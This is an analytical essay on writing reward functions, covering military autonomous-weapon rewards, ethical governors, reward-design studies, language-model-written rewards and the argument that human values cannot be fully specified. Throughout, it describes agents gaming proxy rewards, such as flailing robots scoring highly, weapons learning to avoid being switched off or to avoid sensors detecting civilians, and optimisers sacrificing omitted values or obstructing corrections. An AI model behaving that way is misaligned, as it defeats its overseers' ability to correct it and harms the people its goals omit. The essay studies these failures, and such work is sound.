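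Other settings can change the rate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, 70 points an hour from now are worth practically nothing, so the agent attacks at once for any c below 25. The discount factor here more than triples the penalty needed to make the agent wait, though few people would think of it as an ethical choice.

A penalty fits distinction even less well, because distinction allows no trade-offs. If an agent loses 500 points for destroying a hospital and earns 100 for each launcher, destroying six launchers more than makes up for the hospital. Raising the penalty to a million points still doesn't make the rule absolute. The agent will fire at a launcher if it estimates that the chance of hitting a hospital instead is below about 0.01%.

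A hard limit avoids the trade-off but needs a test that the machine can apply. "Never attack a civilian" depends on who is actually a civilian, and the machine has only an estimate from its sensors. In practice the designer has to write something like "hold fire unless the classifier gives at least a 99% probability that the target is not a civilian", and so still has to choose a number. A person's appearance also may not show whether they are protected, because a soldier who surrenders gains protection, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses it for as long as they do so.

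Proportionality is even harder to specify. A limit of two expected civilian deaths per attack would allow the machine to kill two civilians to destroy a parked truck, which the law might well forbid. It would also prevent the machine from killing three civilians to destroy a launcher about to fire on a city, which the law might allow. Constrained learning can enforce a limit on average harm, but the law applies to each attack separately.

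### A governor outside the score

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed keeping such rules out of the score. His *ethical governor*, developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding, sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and permits fire only if the attack breaks none of them and the mission's orders call for it. A further step searches for the weapon and firing position that would achieve the military objective with the least harm to civilians.

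The advantage of such a governor over a penalty is that no amount of mission success can override it. But it can check only the facts that the rest of the system supplies, and someone still has to specify how much civilian harm is acceptable for each target. It also creates a problem similar to the one with the operator, because a learning agent that earns points only when the governor lets it fire has a reason to approach from an angle at which its sensors detect no civilians.

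DARPA announced the ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) in 2024 to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system would cope with it. The programme's purpose is not to build weapons. Such benchmarks could show that an agent copes well in an empty desert but badly in a crowded market. If developers then trained agents to score well on them, the benchmarks would become proxy rewards, and agents could game them like any other proxy.

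### What governments and the Red Cross require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). US policy also does not tell designers how to weigh one outcome against another.

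Even officials describe the policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". When the 2012 version was still in force, the think tank CSIS pointed out that the policy neither used that phrase nor banned autonomous weapons.

The policy is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was September 3, but Oliverio's report of September 16 still cited the 2023 version as the requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed draft law in June. It would require ways to intervene in or terminate a system's operation, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Congress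 was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

The draft's requirements are useful, but the work on interruption shows a gap in them. A weapon's off switch can work perfectly in a test even though the weapon has learned to avoid situations in which someone would use the switch. The target records could help investigators notice this. Rules also have to be followed, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some military AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines.

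The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example only where no civilians are present. It also wanted human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. Human Rights Watch (2023) also called for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

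The ICRC's limits would make much of the specification problem easier. Proportionality hardly arises for a machine that may attack only missiles in flight over an empty stretch of sea. But armed forces could not use such weapons in many of the places where they expect to fight, and people would still have to make sure that the sea is empty.

### Commanders do not use numbers either

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders routinely weigh lives against military advantage without stating an exchange rate. The law doesn't require one. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. If people can meet that standard without a formula, the lack of a formula can't by itself disqualify a machine.

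This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the right number exists and engineers only have to find it. It does little to help the designer of a reward function, who has to choose a number before the situation arises. A commander decides with the particular street in view and can notice something nobody listed in advance. A commander can also explain the decision afterwards and answer for it, which an agent trained on a weighted sum cannot do beyond reporting the sum.

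Armed forces sometimes use a number to determine who should judge a case. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that any air strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians had to go to the defence secretary or the president, who then judged whether the harm was excessive. A designer could copy this by making an agent refer difficult cases to a person instead of scoring them. The agent would still have to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and the person would need enough time to consider the case. Mysyshyn told Congress that in Ukraine AI has cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes.

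## How well people and language models write rewards

Most designers train an agent, watch it, revise the reward and repeat, as Lockheed Martin's team did with PHANG-MAN. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

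Booth and colleagues also tested how well this loop works. Thirty people from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to train an agent for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

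One correct reward, which follows directly from the goal, gives 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did worse at the real task in at least one layout of the grid. Testing only on an easy layout would have missed many of these faults. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

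Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged each situation separately. They reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and they spaced the rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

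Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. An agent that eats until it gets thirsty earns about 9 points, then loses about 9 on the walk back to the water, when it is both hungry and thirsty. If it stays at the water instead, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

A professional team with more than an hour would probably have caught some of these mistakes. But professional teams also have to choose far more than four numbers, and they seldom have a perfect measure of success to check them against.

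### Rewards that suit one learner

A designer who keeps revising a reward with the same algorithm may *overfit* it, so that the reward works well with that algorithm and its settings but poorly with others. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of the four numbers with Q-learning, ranked them by how long the agents went without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07. When they changed the learning rate α instead, the agreement was 0.11. With one reward, the agents went about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

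Some of this may not be overfitting. The discount factor helps to determine which policy is best, as the aircraft example in the first section shows, and chance also lowers the agreement because each result averages only ten runs. But the rankings also disagreed when Booth and colleagues switched between four algorithms. Only one of the six pairs of algorithms had an agreement above 0.2. In the most extreme case, the same reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. Thirty further runs gave roughly 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but chance had exaggerated it.

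The participants also overfitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that produced four or more extra steps without hunger per run with at least one of three standard algorithms. Four steps is a low threshold, but one participant discarded a reward that averaged 28 steps without hunger per run with one algorithm and submitted another that averaged 0.2.

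Overfitting can distort research. If a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm and then runs older algorithms on the same reward, the new one has an unfair advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and is used to score every agent, and one that the designer may tune to help training. PHANG-MAN's designers had both, because the contest supplied its own score.

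### The crash rate that a reward allows

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at rewards that researchers had published. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them closely, and developed eight checks, most of which need no training. Four of them reveal faults:

- The reward contains shaping terms without a guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping.
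- It ranks two runs in the opposite order from the one that people agree on.
- It allows more risk than people would accept.
- Trained agents exploit a loophole in it.

The other four are warning signs:

- An outcome that matters is missing.
- Two terms count the same outcome.
- The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's performance.
- The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a run.

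At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. All eight teams that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues read closely gave a thorough description of the problem.

The ranking check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the crash scored higher. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point per second of driving and loses 100 for a crash, driving for five minutes and then crashing scores 200, while staying parked scores 0.

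The risk check adds a successful trip. If p is the chance of success and G is the return of a trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a car earns 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking score equally on average when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. Driving therefore scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. To raise this threshold to a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to increase the penalty from 50 points to about a million.

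The most cautious of the nine rewards would still favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculation also ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

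Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained driving agent crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts a million points, the agent may learn never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. This requires the designer to know the true value, which trial and error does not provide.

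### What the ground-combat reward allows

The same calculation works for the reward from the TigerClaw scenario, which gives +10 for crossing the riverbed, +10 for each enemy unit destroyed and −10 for each own unit lost. Assume that Blue can stay safely on its own bank for 0 points, and ignore discounting. If a unit either crosses, for +10, or dies on the way, for −10, attacking breaks even when the chance of success is one half. If a successful unit also destroys one enemy unit, success is worth 20, and

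20p − 10(1 − p) = 0

gives p = 1/3. The reward therefore favours attacking even if nearly two out of three units die before they cross.

*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022) describes the aim of this reward as eliminating the enemy while preserving Blue's own units. It gives the 10 points for "the Blue Force crossing", which could mean they are awarded once for the whole force, whereas Dabholkar and colleagues describe awarding them for each unit. The table shows how much this difference matters for a force of ten units.

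| Outcome | Paid per unit | Paid once |
|---|---|---|
| Blue stays on its own bank | 0 | 0 |
| All cross, destroy five enemies and survive | 150 | 60 |
| All cross, destroy five enemies and lose six units | 90 | 0 |
| All cross, destroy five enemies and lose all ten units | 50 | −40 |

If the reward is given per unit, Blue scores higher by losing its entire force to destroy half as many enemies than by staying put. Blue breaks even when it loses one more unit than it destroys if the reward is given only once.

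A commander can also use the formula to calculate the penalty from an acceptable survival rate. Suppose an attack is worthwhile only when at least nine units in ten survive, and each survivor crosses and destroys one enemy. The penalty L for a lost unit then has to satisfy 20 × 0.9 = L × 0.1, so L is 180 points instead of 10. An agent that starts training with this penalty might never attack, so here too the designer might have to phase it in.

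### Language models in the loop

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write and revise rewards. In Eureka, one of the first such systems, the model takes a description of the task and the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The software trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It then gives the model a record of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training and prompts it for improved versions. Text2Reward, from the same year, starts from a written instruction and can revise the reward using comments from a person who has watched the agent.

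Many variants followed, but their tests differed too much for a fair comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. The BIRD team compared six methods on simulated robots. Five trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trained four. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the one supplied with each task, which the team calls the *reference reward*.

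A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, was the strongest on three of the four sets of tasks. Otherwise no method was consistently better than another. The team also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
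- ranking rewards by success at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 comparisons, one of these could have come out ahead by chance. Many of the choices that made no clear difference were the team's own ideas.

These systems do well partly because they make many attempts. In one example from a real run, Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. The arm succeeded in 89% of trials with the best reward and in none with the worst. The team also had Eureka write 16 rewards for each of ten tasks, either all at once or over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on three of the harder tasks and made little difference on the other seven.

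### High scores and strange behaviour

Two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had completed its task and, in most clips, whether it had done so naturally. They did not know which method had produced each clip.

For simple tasks with a robot arm, the ratings for completion agreed well with the benchmark's scores (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Of 67 humanoid policies that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. All nine flailed wildly, and the raters judged them unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching an itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A second score in the same simulator,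 meant to reflect patients' preferences, was low for this policy, so a designer who checked both scores would have seen a warning.

There were only two raters, both members of the team, and they agreed much less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). The humanoid result doesn't depend much on fine judgements, though, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. The team also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

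People had written that reference reward. Most of the methods used it, or a similar measure of success, to choose among the language model's rewards, so improving the search could just make it better at finding loopholes in that measure. Using a model that judges policies from videos instead introduces other errors. On the most successful policies, one such model's ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

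### Checking a reward without training

Watching trained agents takes a lot of resources, and the designer can do it only after committing to a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing rankings instead. A person who knows the task ranks some runs, the designer calculates how the reward would rank them, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures the agreement. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

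One reward function gives a car 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The four options (a successful trip, the parked car, this driver and a crash) form six pairs. The reward's ranking and most people's ranking disagree about one pair, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

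Potential-based shaping doesn't change the task, so it is useful that it doesn't change the coefficient either, provided all the runs start in the same way. However, the coefficient counts every pair equally. A reward that ranked the parked car above the successful trip, and got every other pair right, would also score 0.67, even though it would produce a car that never leaves. The designer therefore needs to see which pairs the reward ranks wrongly as well as the coefficient.

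In a test with Hungry Thirsty, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the task's true score, so it contained no human mistakes. The participants also didn't have to write a reward themselves.

The choice of runs matters too. Ranking only ordinary boat races would not show that circling in a lagoon scores higher than finishing. For the ground battle, an officer would have to rank at least one run in which the whole force crosses and dies, or the ranking might not expose the problem with the per-unit reward.

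Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and build the reward without any runs. One language model plays a person with a goal, and another interviews it. Together they write a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. The software generates pairs of outcomes by choosing values for these features, asks which is better, and fits weights to the answers. It mostly chooses pairs where the earlier answers leave the most doubt.

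They tested this method, called EARS, on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly. The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for two versions of the insulin task. A careful person could have written the realistic description, while a model that had read the code of the correct reward wrote the detailed one.

| Goal | Description | Written directly | EARS |
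|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce health risks | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Reduce health risks | Detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Reduce cost and risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Reduce cost and risk of death | Detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A more detailed description of the goal of reducing health risks did not help the model that wrote the reward directly. It scored 0.16 with no description of the goal, so the descriptions had added little. Each average covers only three attempts, and the results varied a lot. EARS did worse than direct writing on one version of the traffic task.

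A language model also answered the questions about which outcome was better. In a separate test, the answers came from a formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to the same 500 runs they later used for scoring, which probably made that test easier. They have not yet tried the method with people, who might struggle to compare outcomes that could never happen.

Another approach replaces the numbers with tests of a whole run. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, lets the designer write pass-or-fail tests that define success and separate measures of progress that guide learning. For an escort aircraft, the tests might be that it returns with at least a fifth of its fuel and that its partner survives, and its distance from the partner might measure progress. The algorithm learns a reward by comparing runs, first by the tests they pass. Yu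 and colleagues report that this matched or beat hand-written rewards on a standard set of simulated control tasks. The main mistake in the Hungry Thirsty study was misjudging how rewards for single steps add up. Designers who write tests don't have to make that judgment, but they still have to choose the thresholds.

### Better at what, and judged by whom

BIRD states that rewards written by language models typically "far surpass human-written ones". It compares the automated methods only with one another, so the claim rests on earlier work such as Eureka.

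Other studies do include a human-designed reward. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), agents that had to move in formation without hitting obstacles reached a 100% success rate sooner with a language model's reward than with a human's. The model revised its reward after each evaluation, so the study compares a search with a single human design, and it measures how quickly the agents learned.

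The racing game Gran Turismo is a harder test, because the opponent is GT Sophy, Sony AI's expert-level racing agent. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote the rewards, and a person commented on the results between rounds. All ten agents trained this way stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, and three beat GT Sophy. Without the human comments, only three of ten stayed within the limits, and one beat GT Sophy. Language models can therefore write rewards that match or beat expert work in a difficult task, but here they did so much more reliably when a person judged the driving.

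These results support a narrower claim than the BIRD team's. Given a good measure of success and enough computing power, a language model can find a reward from which an agent learns to score highly on that measure. People have rarely had the same chance. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four rewards each in an hour, a tenth as many as the policies trained in most BIRD searches. The number of attempts isn't the only thing that matters, since the BIRD method that trained only four policies lost less performance than the tenfold difference would suggest, but a fair comparison would give people and language models the same number.

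Choosing the measure is a different skill. As the language models in BIRD revised their rewards, the rewards did not move closer to the human-written references. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance from the reference fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. This did no obvious harm, because rewards closer to the reference did not train better policies. The result suggests that the models were improving a training aid rather than inferring what the tasks' designers valued. Air combat has no measure like lap time that settles which reward is better. Experts can choose badly there too, and Toubman's reward terms for time and missiles did not help.

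*LLM-ALSO* (2026) lets language models propose only potential-based shaping terms for teams of agents, and its software adopts a proposal only if it does well in a trial. The original reward always provides the final score. The models therefore cannot make training easier by lowering the penalty for a lost unit. But if the original penalty is too low, the agents will still learn to accept losses.

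## The argument that values cannot be written out in full

A language model can improve a reward only against some measure of success, and people still have to decide what that measure includes. Since at least 1960, several writers have argued that nobody can make this decision completely enough for a powerful machine. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Sacrifice.* A strong optimiser, meaning an agent that is very good at finding whatever scores highest, gives up anything its reward omits if this buys more of what the reward includes.
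2. *Many values.* What people care about has many parts.
3. *No complete list.* Nobody can write down all the parts, and how much of one is worth how much of another, before the agent acts.
4. *Conclusion.* A hand-written reward for a powerful agent that acts in the open world will therefore go badly wrong.

### From Wiener to Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the earliest versions of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could survive enough such wars to train a machine on them, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including national survival.

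Wiener also described an automatic bottle factory that maximises production. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In both examples, the machine acts too fast for people to correct it. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

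Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), argued for the other two premises with a story about a device that can bring about any outcome its user can define. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so the user asks the device to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

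Each correction reveals another thing the user values, such as her health, her peace of mind or the life of the family dog. It also raises the question of whether the rescue would be worth other losses, such as the life of a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description of a person's judgements exists, but thinks it is long and that nobody can predict which parts a given plan will involve. People also overlook dangerous plans because they would never consider such plans themselves.

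Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named such failures *perverse instantiation*, in which the machine satisfies the stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed the *reward engineering principle*, that designing rewards that produce the right behaviour becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous.

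In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which might be a poor match for what people intended. Even if the machine understood their intention, it would not necessarily act on it. Soares points out that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet this gives them no reason to reject contraception. He therefore looked for ways to make a machine learn values and pursue them.

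Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) extended the criticism to the whole field. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the term "standard model" for AI in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. In a passage quoted in Quanta Magazine, Russell says a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and "humans who have an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly".

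*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares bad rewards to incomplete contracts and rejects the explanation that careless engineers are to blame. Economists and legal scholars have long known that contracts leave things out because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every case takes too much work. Human workers fill many of the gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong, but a machine given only a reward function cannot do this.

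### A bottle factory with a bank loan

The sacrifice premise has a mathematical model behind it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes that a person values, and assume the following:

- More of any attribute is better for the person if the others stay the same.
- The attributes share limited resources, so more of one eventually requires less of another.
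- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps raising its reward as far as it will go.

Suppose the owner of Wiener's factory values only bottles and money. The owner has 100 units of money, and each batch of bottles costs 1 unit, so y = 100 − x units are left after x batches. Each extra batch is less useful than the last, so the owner values the result at 20√x + y. The machine's reward is x alone.

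| Batches of bottles (reward) | Money left | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 225 | −125 | 175 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 900 | −800 | −200 |

If the machine starts with 25 batches already made, the owner gains at first. After 100 batches, each additional batch costs more than it is worth. The machine stops only when the money runs out, so the outcome depends on how much the owner can borrow. If the bank refuses to lend, production ends at 100 batches, which is the best possible result. A credit limit of 300 leaves the owner worse off than at the start, and with unlimited credit the loss has no limit.

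Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles at some final state, every attribute missing from its reward is at its lowest possible value. They also show that the person ends up below any given level of well-being if two conditions hold. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds whichever attributes the designer rewards, as long as at least one is left out.

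Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The result from this model is stronger in one respect, because training moves the agent towards the policies where the disagreement between the imperfect reward and the true one is worst.

But the damage can be modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website scored on four attributes that count equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 1 on revenue and engagement and 7 on the other two, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, so the total falls to 14.1. If the reward also included variety, the total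 would rise to 17.3. A longer list of attributes can therefore help a lot even when it is incomplete.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that values compete for shared resources. A delivery machine rewarded only for delivering parcels will still look after its van, because it needs the van to deliver them. The model leaves out such cases, so it supports only the narrower premise that a strong optimiser sacrifices omitted values that compete with the rewarded ones. This is disastrous only if those values can fall very far, as they can when lives are at stake.

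### Small tasks and modest optimisation

A program can learn to play checkers without a theory of human values. An agent in a combat simulator can turn, climb and fire, but it cannot cause financial harm, so its reward function does not need to penalize such harm. Some defenders of the argument accept that narrow tasks do not require a full account of human values. In a 2017 talk, Soares recommended starting with goals of limited scope instead of trying to solve all of morality first.

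However, a limited goal does not guarantee limited means. Soares illustrated this with the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom gets 1 point for a full cauldron and is 99% sure the cauldron is full. If another bucket raises this to 99.9%, the broom gains 0.009 points on average, and its reward function subtracts nothing for wet floors. The designer can tell the broom to stop at 99%, but it could still flood the room to reach 99%.

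A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by stopping training early, as Karwowski and colleagues proposed. This works as long as the agent stays weak. Pan and colleagues found that some faulty rewards did little harm with small networks but much more with larger ones, and developers usually want the more capable agent.

A different objection is that an AI system can be safe without sharing all of people's values. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities for "rogue behavior". They apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes and need not resemble human motives. Yudkowsky has also written that the practical difficulty is building a powerful AI that does not kill everyone, which is a much lower standard than giving it exact human values.

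A short list of forbidden actions might prevent the worst outcomes without a complete list of values. The designer would still have to make the agent recognise those actions in situations nobody foresaw, which is difficult even for a rule against attacking civilians.

So the conclusion does not apply to narrow tasks in closed environments, such as those given to nearly all the combat agents described so far. It would start to apply if developers used the same reward to train an agent to fly a real aircraft over a town, since the simulator may never have contained a town. Such an agent would be dangerous with an incomplete reward unless something else reliably limited its actions.

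### Penalties for side effects

If nobody can list everything worth protecting, perhaps the designer can penalize change in general. Taylor and colleagues (2016) distinguish research on making goals easier to specify from research on systems that avoid large side effects even when their objective is imperfect.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two proposals of the latter kind. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested that an AI should receive a large penalty for making the world differ from how it would have been if the AI had never existed. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and others proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The agent receives a penalty for breaking a vase, because it can never return to a state with the vase intact, but little or no penalty for moving the vase aside, because it can put it back.

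Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, anything that raises the robot's reward also benefits the person if the robot keeps every attribute omitted from the reward at its starting level and the reward values the remaining attributes as the person does. But they say that keeping a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is a fundamentally difficult problem.

The bottle factory illustrates another difficulty. Each batch costs money, so a machine that must leave the money untouched can't make any more bottles. Suppose the designer instead rewards the machine for the bottles' value to the owner, and subtracts k points for each unit of money it spends:

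20√x − k × (money spent).

With k = 2, the machine stays at 25 batches. With k = 1, it makes 100, which is best for the owner, and with k = 0.5, it makes 400. The right penalty is the exchange rate between bottles and money, which the designer had left out.

A general penalty still has an advantage over a list, because it can protect things the designer never thought of. But it may also penalize changes the designer wants. A medical robot that saves a patient, for example, changes the future a great deal. The problem is worse for a military agent, since destroying a missile launcher is as irreversible as destroying a hospital. To permit the first and prevent the second, the designer again needs a list, this time of acceptable irreversible changes.

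Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a reward that people keep revising. The factory's owner, for example, could review production after every few batches and switch the machine off at 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can gain steadily by rewarding the attributes that matter most at the moment and updating the reward as those change. The proof requires the robot not to waste resources or obstruct the updates, and to be slow enough for the person to react. Wiener worried that fast machines would not leave people that time. Without the condition about waste, the person can rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

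These remedies weaken the conclusion. It still holds for a fixed reward that doesn't protect what it omits, but a designer who can't list every value may be able to limit the damage with a well-chosen penalty or frequent corrections. The methods need testing outside simple models before anyone relies on them for a powerful agent.

### Language models as judges of value

Perhaps nobody has to write out the list of values, because a machine has already learned it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought.

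Barnett claimed that the argument's proponents had expected two difficulties: writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making an AI care about maximising it. He did not accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He distinguished understanding from an explicit function because a system that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 stated its judgements openly, so he thought developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the function's output. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values instead of having programmers write them by hand.

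Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that predicting what people approve of had never seemed to be the hard part. He added that getting something into an AI's preferences becomes harder and more dangerous when the thing is complicated. In May 2024, he added a note to the story of the burning building, saying that it was about how complex human values are, not whether a superintelligence could understand them.

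Others argued about how much a good judge helps. One MIRI defender remarked that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Someone replied that a person on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to check every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning. Vojta Kovarik agreed that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that this would survive much stronger optimisation.

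Barnett is right that a language model removes much of the need to write a list. A designer can ask it about the dog, the murderer and the Bach fugue, and get sensible answers to questions nobody had prepared for. But a model that evaluates ordinary plans reliably may misjudge the plans a strong optimiser finds.

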